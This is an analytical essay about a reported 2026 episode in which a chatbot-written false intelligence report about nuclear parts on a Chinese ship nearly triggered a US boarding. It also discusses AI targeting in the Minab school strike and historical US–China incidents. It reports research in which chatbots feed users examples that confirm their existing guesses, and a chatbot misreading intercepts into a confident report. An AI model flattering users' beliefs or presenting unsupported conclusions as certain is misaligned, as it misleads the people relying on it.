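In February 2026, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton studied what happens when a chatbot reinforces a person's first guess. They asked 557 people to find a hidden rule behind sequences of three numbers, with an AI supplying further examples. People given unbiased examples of the true rule found it about five times as often as people using an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot tended to give examples that matched what the person already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", the researchers wrote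 in a passage Defense One quoted.

An analyst who already suspected a nuclear shipment could have made the same mistake, but it is unclear whether the suspicion came from the analyst or the chatbot.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University studied something closer to office work in a 2025 survey. They collected 936 examples of how 319 people used generative AI in their jobs. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about the task, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Participants described their own thinking, so the survey can't show that trusting AI caused them to think less.

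None of the three studies tested intelligence analysts handling classified material. Training could make analysts more careful than ordinary participants, or a heavy workload could make them less careful.

### Why the readers trusted it

Unlike the participants in these studies, who knew they were using AI, the officers who read the false report may well not have known that AI was involved, because officials only discovered its use during the recheck. The officers were trusting a colleague's work, as military staff do every day.

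The standard format encouraged that trust, and AI-written text also lacks clues that might make a reader suspicious. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that AI "washes away signals about who the author is". An officer who knows an analyst's writing may notice when a paragraph sounds unusually certain or avoids a familiar technical term, but that is much harder when a chatbot wrote the whole report in a standard style.

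Access to the sources may have been another problem. The government restricts who can see signals intelligence, so some readers probably couldn't open the intercepts behind the report. Because the report circulated widely, each reader could have assumed that someone with better access had already checked them. Officers also had a strong incentive to pass the warning on, since ignoring a true report about nuclear weapons parts could end their careers.

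Wartime adds pressure to act. A former senior military official told Defense One that demand for new targets grows as a war goes on and the military works through its prepared targets. The official suspected that the rush to deploy AI was also why the Pentagon had no measures to maintain the judgment of people using it. The official was speaking about the military in general, before the planned boarding became public.

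### How much should a second check count?

Such cargoes are so rare that most alarms about them would be false, but a second check can greatly change the odds. To use invented figures, suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons program, and that a check flags 90 percent of those ships and 1 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for a million ships.

| Stage | Ships with nuclear parts | Innocent ships | Chance that a ship in this group has the parts |
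| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The check flags the ship | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Someone rewrites the result as a formal report | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second, independent check also flags it | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

The check is 90 times as likely to flag a guilty ship as an innocent one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 90 to 9,999 after the first flag, and reach 8,100 to 9,999 after the second. Having a chatbot rewrite the result doesn't change the odds, because a chatbot can write an equally good report about either kind of ship.

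The second check helps this much only if it is independent. If the second reviewer repeats the first result half the time and does a proper check the other half, a ship flagged twice has only about a 1.7 percent chance of carrying the parts. Nearly all the benefit disappears, because most of the innocent ships flagged twice got their second flag from a reviewer who copied the first mistake.

The result also depends on the starting probability, which the existing intelligence about the Chinese ship presumably raised. If 1 in 100 ships with similar intelligence carried nuclear parts, one flag would raise the chance that a given ship carried them to about 48 percent, and two independent flags would raise it to about 99 percent. At 48 percent, tracking the ship and preparing a team could be reasonable while someone else read the intercepts.

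Nobody knows the real rates. A reviewer who opens the original documents can also find the exact sentence that the chatbot misread, which is more useful than another yes-or-no flag.

### The school in Minab

Nobody caught the mistake before the Minab strike, which the senators also wanted investigated. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Other accounts give somewhat different totals.

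The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

People briefed on early findings told CNN that CENTCOM had produced the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that investigators had found that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

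Those reviews are like the one in the example where the reviewer repeats the first result. If everyone consults the same old entry, a fifth review adds little to the first. The school's website or a comparison of recent and older satellite images would have been independent evidence.

### Was AI to blame for the school strike?

People suspected AI early because the US military was using it heavily to choose targets. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, combines images and intelligence from many sources and used Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets. According to Air Force Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked it.

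Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for Semafor that the base had probably been on a target list the military compiled over decades. AI mostly helped find moving or unknown targets. People would normally have reviewed the base again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

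Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in more information than human reviewers and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible if the system is told to run such a search, but software that only reads the official database would have found the same outdated entry. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted targets automatically checked against services such as Google Maps, with humans reviewing any mismatch.

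The senators cited reports that an AI platform had used outdated map data, which is compatible with the human error that investigators found. People failed to update the database, and Maven may then have used its data to rank the target or plan the strike. No public evidence shows whether Maven handled the school's coordinates, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a full explanation.

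Even if AI had no part in choosing the school, it could have affected the review by increasing the number of targets. A thousand targets in a day works out to about one every minute and a half, though many people work in parallel and some of the review happens in advance. Air Force Times also cites a Politico report that Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

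The strongest evidence so far suggests that old data and poor human checking led to the school strike, while CNN's sources blame a chatbot for the false claim about the Chinese ship. In both cases, a review of the usual paperwork could have missed the error because the paperwork contained it. The officials who stopped the boarding had a single ship to examine and could still call off the operation, whereas the reviewers in the Minab case had one familiar entry on a very long list.

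## Could the boarding have started a war?

CNN's source said that the false report "almost started a war", but the quotation doesn't say with whom. The headline on Campbell's article added "with China", which is the natural reading. For that to happen, four things had to follow if officials had missed the error:

1. The team boards the ship.
2. Someone is killed or badly hurt, or US forces seize the ship.
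3. China responds with force, and not only with protests or economic pressure.
4. Neither side backs down after the first clash.

The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953, so no precedent covers the whole sequence, though most of the steps have precedents.

### Would anyone have been hurt?

The team would probably have reached the ship, as other US teams did that spring. Violence was less likely. By 8 June the Navy had redirected 134 ships and disabled seven, according to Xinhua's *U.S. military disables tanker bound for Iran in Gulf of Oman* (2026), so it had fired on about 5 percent of those ships. All seven crews had disobeyed orders. The latest ship disabled was the Marivex, an empty Palau-flagged tanker. A fighter jet fired a precision munition into its engineering and steering spaces. Such a strike stops a ship but could easily kill anyone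 working there.

A Chinese crew would probably have obeyed. The Miami Herald's *US Blockade Stops Ships in Hormuz Strait* reported that in the first days of the blockade, the Chinese tanker Rich Starry seemed to have escaped through the Strait of Hormuz but then went back into the Persian Gulf.

A surprise boarding is riskier because the crew may mistake the team for pirates. The ship might also have had armed guards. In May, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Iran seized a support vessel belonging to Sinoguards, a Chinese maritime security firm, apparently to show that it would not permit armed protection even for ships sailing on China's behalf. If guards had fired at an unidentified helicopter, the search could have become a gunfight.

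A seizure seems more likely than a death. If commanders still believed the report, they might have taken the ship and its crew to a port where they could open every container. The Maritime Executive reported that after US forces captured the Iranian container ship Touska in April, they released six of its 28 crew members while Iran kept pressing for the other 22. Beijing could have played down a short search, but it could not have played down the US holding Chinese sailors in custody.

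### The Yinhe, 1993

The closest precedent for the accusation is the case of the Yinhe, a container ship owned by a Chinese state company. It left the port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. US intelligence had learned that Iran had ordered ingredients for chemical weapons from China, and tracked and photographed the ship from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). American officials said it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which are used to make mustard gas and nerve agents.

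John Tkacik, a China specialist at the State Department's intelligence bureau, remembered thinking this was "solid gold intelligence". In an interview that van Heijst (2018) excerpted for a diplomatic history project, he said it went into the president's daily briefing. Word then spread that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, planned to stop the ship on the high seas. The CIA worried that if Washington told Beijing what it knew, the Chinese would get rid of the evidence.

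Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container listed on the manifest. They couldn't check the claim about its contents, because the containers stood too close together for anyone to open the doors.

US officials first tried quietly to persuade China to call the ship home. In early August, Beijing made the dispute public. It accused the US of bullying and said the cargo for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts. US warships would not let the Yinhe go beyond the Strait of Hormuz, and the United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, refused to let it dock at Dubai, The Independent reported. The ship was stuck in international waters for about three weeks. According to Chinese accounts, the US also cut off the ship's GPS signal.

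Negotiators found a solution that let both governments save face. The ship would dock at Dammam, in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi officials would direct the search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). Tkacik recalled that about 23 CIA employees came, went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The inspectors then searched the rest of the ship's 600 containers and found no chemicals in those either.

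The State Department admitted on 4 September that the chemicals were not on board. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the department's spokesman called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologize, and that some officials privately insisted the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, later offered another explanation, that the chemicals had appeared on an early version of the manifest but Chinese customs had restricted them.

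China demanded a public apology and $13 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, Beijing also used the American mistake to cast doubt on US claims that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, and to help its bid for the 2000 Olympics, which was weeks from a vote. China got neither the apology nor the money, but President Jiang Zemin still adopted a policy of avoiding confrontation with Washington, despite hardliners' objections.

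The Yinhe incident is good evidence that Beijing can put up with a false accusation and weeks of harassment without using force. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a boarding, because American troops never forced their way onto the ship. China's navy also could have done very little about the harassment in the Persian Gulf in 1993.

### When Chinese citizens died

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter jet and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea, near the island of Hainan. The EP-3 had been listening in on Chinese military communications. The introduction to Tang's *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009) explains that the EP-3 was inside China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a country controls resources. Tang was China's foreign minister when the planes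 collided.

The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

China wanted a full apology, but the US refused because it blamed Wang for flying too close. The two sides settled on a letter in which the American ambassador said the US was "very sorry" for Wang's death and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. The letter accepted no blame for the collision, but Beijing could present it at home as an apology, and China released the crew.

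The governments never agreed on what had happened. At talks in Beijing on 18 and 19 April, the head of the Chinese delegation still said that the American plane had rammed the fighter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001). China returned the disassembled EP-3 in July.

An earlier case was deadlier and, like the planned boarding, began with bad intelligence. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US said the CIA had picked the wrong building. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with the US. The US apologized and later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy.

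Neither case matches a boarding that goes wrong, because US commanders would have chosen to board the Chinese ship. Nobody ordered the collision, and the US insisted that it had not meant to hit the embassy, though many in China never believed that. The US did use force on purpose in February 2023, when it shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese Foreign Ministry protested against an attack on a "civilian unmanned airship" in *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023), and China took no military action. But the balloon had nobody on board. No recent case involves US forces killing Chinese civilians in a deliberate use of force, so any prediction of China's response is a guess.

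### The "gift from China"

Beijing's response to the US capture of the Iranian cargo ship Touska gives the best idea of how China was behaving in spring 2026. US forces captured the ship on 19 April on its way from China to Iran. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun expressed concern about the "forced interception" and urged everyone to respect the ceasefire (Lee and Chen, 2026, *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship*, Reuters).

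Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, then wrote on X that the ship was linked to shipments of chemicals for missiles. Guo replied that it was "a foreign container ship" and that China opposed "any malicious association and speculation", according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026).

President Trump repeated the accusation more vaguely on 21 April, telling CNBC that the ship had carried some things that weren't very nice: "A gift from China perhaps, I don't know." About a week earlier, he had announced that Xi had promised not to send weapons to Iran. Trump said he thought he'd had an understanding with Xi, "but that's alright. That's the way the war goes right?", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Trump says ship seized by US had 'gift from China' for Iran*.

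On 24 April, Guo again rejected accusations that "lack a factual basis". Trump gave no details. In *China rejects Trump accusation that intercepted Iran ship was 'gift from China'*, Cash and Blanchard (2026) reported that maritime security sources thought the ship was probably carrying dual-use goods. The head of Iran's state shipping line says it carried medical supplies, including some for dialysis patients.

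The quarrel between Washington and Beijing did not escalate publicly, and in May Trump went to Beijing for a summit with Xi. Iran's military had vowed to retaliate for what it called armed piracy, but Iran later said it had not sent troops to retake the ship because it feared for the crew. In October the shipping line's chief said Iran would take the case to international courts, according to Xinhua's *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce* (2026). He called the seizure a war crime and accused the US of taking 28 hostages, but the article mentions no deaths.

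China's mild response is only partly reassuring, because the Touska was an Iranian ship. Guo made a point of calling it foreign, which he could not have done with a ship registered in China.

### What was different in spring 2026

A boarding would have been more dangerous than in 1993 because the US was at war, or in a shaky ceasefire, and its crews had reason to expect an attack at any time. An Iranian boat or drone near the Chinese ship could also have set off shooting that had nothing to do with China.

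The nuclear accusation would also have been hard to drop. China is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to help a country like Iran get nuclear weapons. If the US had made the accusation publicly, China would have had to answer it, and the US would have found it awkward to release the ship after a quick search. Trump had started talking about the Touska's cargo within two days of its capture, so he might not have kept quiet about this ship's cargo.

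China's navy has sent escort groups to the Gulf of Aden since 2008 and opened a base in Djibouti, in East Africa, in 2017. But these groups normally consist of two warships and a supply ship, and Djibouti is more than 1,000 nautical miles from the Gulf of Oman. A Chinese warship would probably have arrived after the boarding was over and faced an American force with two aircraft carriers. If the boarding was planned for the Red Sea, Chinese ships could have been much closer.

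A Chinese leader who wanted to retaliate had better options. China could have limited exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, as it did during the 2025 trade dispute. It could also have detained an American ship or pressured US forces near Taiwan, where China's forces are far stronger. Pressure near Taiwan is the most worrying option, because it would have moved the crisis to a place where both sides had many more weapons.

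Both governments also had reasons to keep a boarding quiet. Trump wanted Xi's help in pressing Iran to accept peace terms, and China wanted the Strait of Hormuz open. If the boarding was planned for the weeks before the May summit, officials on both sides were already talking regularly and would have wanted the summit to go ahead.

### Hotlines and AI failures

The two presidents have had a direct phone line since 1998, and the two defense ministries agreed to set one up in 2008. A 2014 agreement covers encounters between their warships and military aircraft, but it was not written for boardings of merchant ships. The phone lines also help only if someone answers. After the EP-3 collision, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing, and after the US shot down the balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

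A hotline would have been more useful after the boarding than before it. In 1993 China correctly told the US that the Yinhe had no chemical weapons ingredients on board, and the US didn't believe it. American officials who thought a ship was smuggling nuclear parts would hardly have warned Beijing in advance or trusted a denial. But once the search had found nothing, they could have used the hotline to explain the mistake before the ship's crew or Trump gave the first public account.

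The Chinese analysts whom Feng interviewed want measures specific to AI. Shen Yi, the Fudan University researcher who called for ways to contain technical failures, described cooperation on AI safety as a practical requirement for crisis management. He argued that safeguards become more urgent as technological competition speeds up and Washington grows more anxious about China.

Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, so the article fits what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. It presents AI errors as an American problem and does not discuss the Chinese military's own use of AI. Shen's argument is still sensible, because if one side could say quickly and credibly that a chatbot had caused an operation, the other would have less reason to treat it as a deliberate provocation. But "the AI did it" is also a convenient excuse. To be convincing, the US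 might have had to show China some of the false report, which was partly based on secret intercepts.

Both sides may have some interest in such an agreement. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it would work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said the US could not get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense, but that China seemed more interested in engaging on AI. In 2024 the two governments had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement would not have covered an analyst asking a chatbot about a ship.

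### How close was "almost"?

The table puts invented numbers on the four steps. Each is the chance of that step if the ones above it have already happened.

| Step | Optimistic guess | Pessimistic guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team boards the ship | 80% | 95% |
| Someone is killed or badly hurt, or US forces seize the ship | 10% | 50% |
| China responds with force | 1% | 10% |
| Neither side backs down | 10% | 30% |
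| All four, ending in war | 0.008% | 1.4% |

The estimates range from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 70. Readers are most likely to disagree about China's response. Assuming a 50 percent chance that Beijing would have used force raises the pessimistic total to about 7 percent, but the precedents give little support for a chance that high.

The source may also have been thinking of a war with Iran. If the boarding was planned during the ceasefire, a public claim that Iran was importing parts for a nuclear weapon could have given the US a reason to start bombing again. A war could arguably have started more easily this way, since China would not have had to do anything, but this assumes that the ship was heading for Iran. If the boarding was planned for March, the US and Iran were already fighting.

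Saying that the US and China "almost" went to war looks like an exaggeration. Judging by the precedents, the boarding would probably have caused a bad diplomatic crisis, perhaps with a detained crew and weeks of argument over the wording of an apology. But even a 1 in 70 chance of war between two nuclear powers would be an enormous risk to take over a cargo that nobody had checked.
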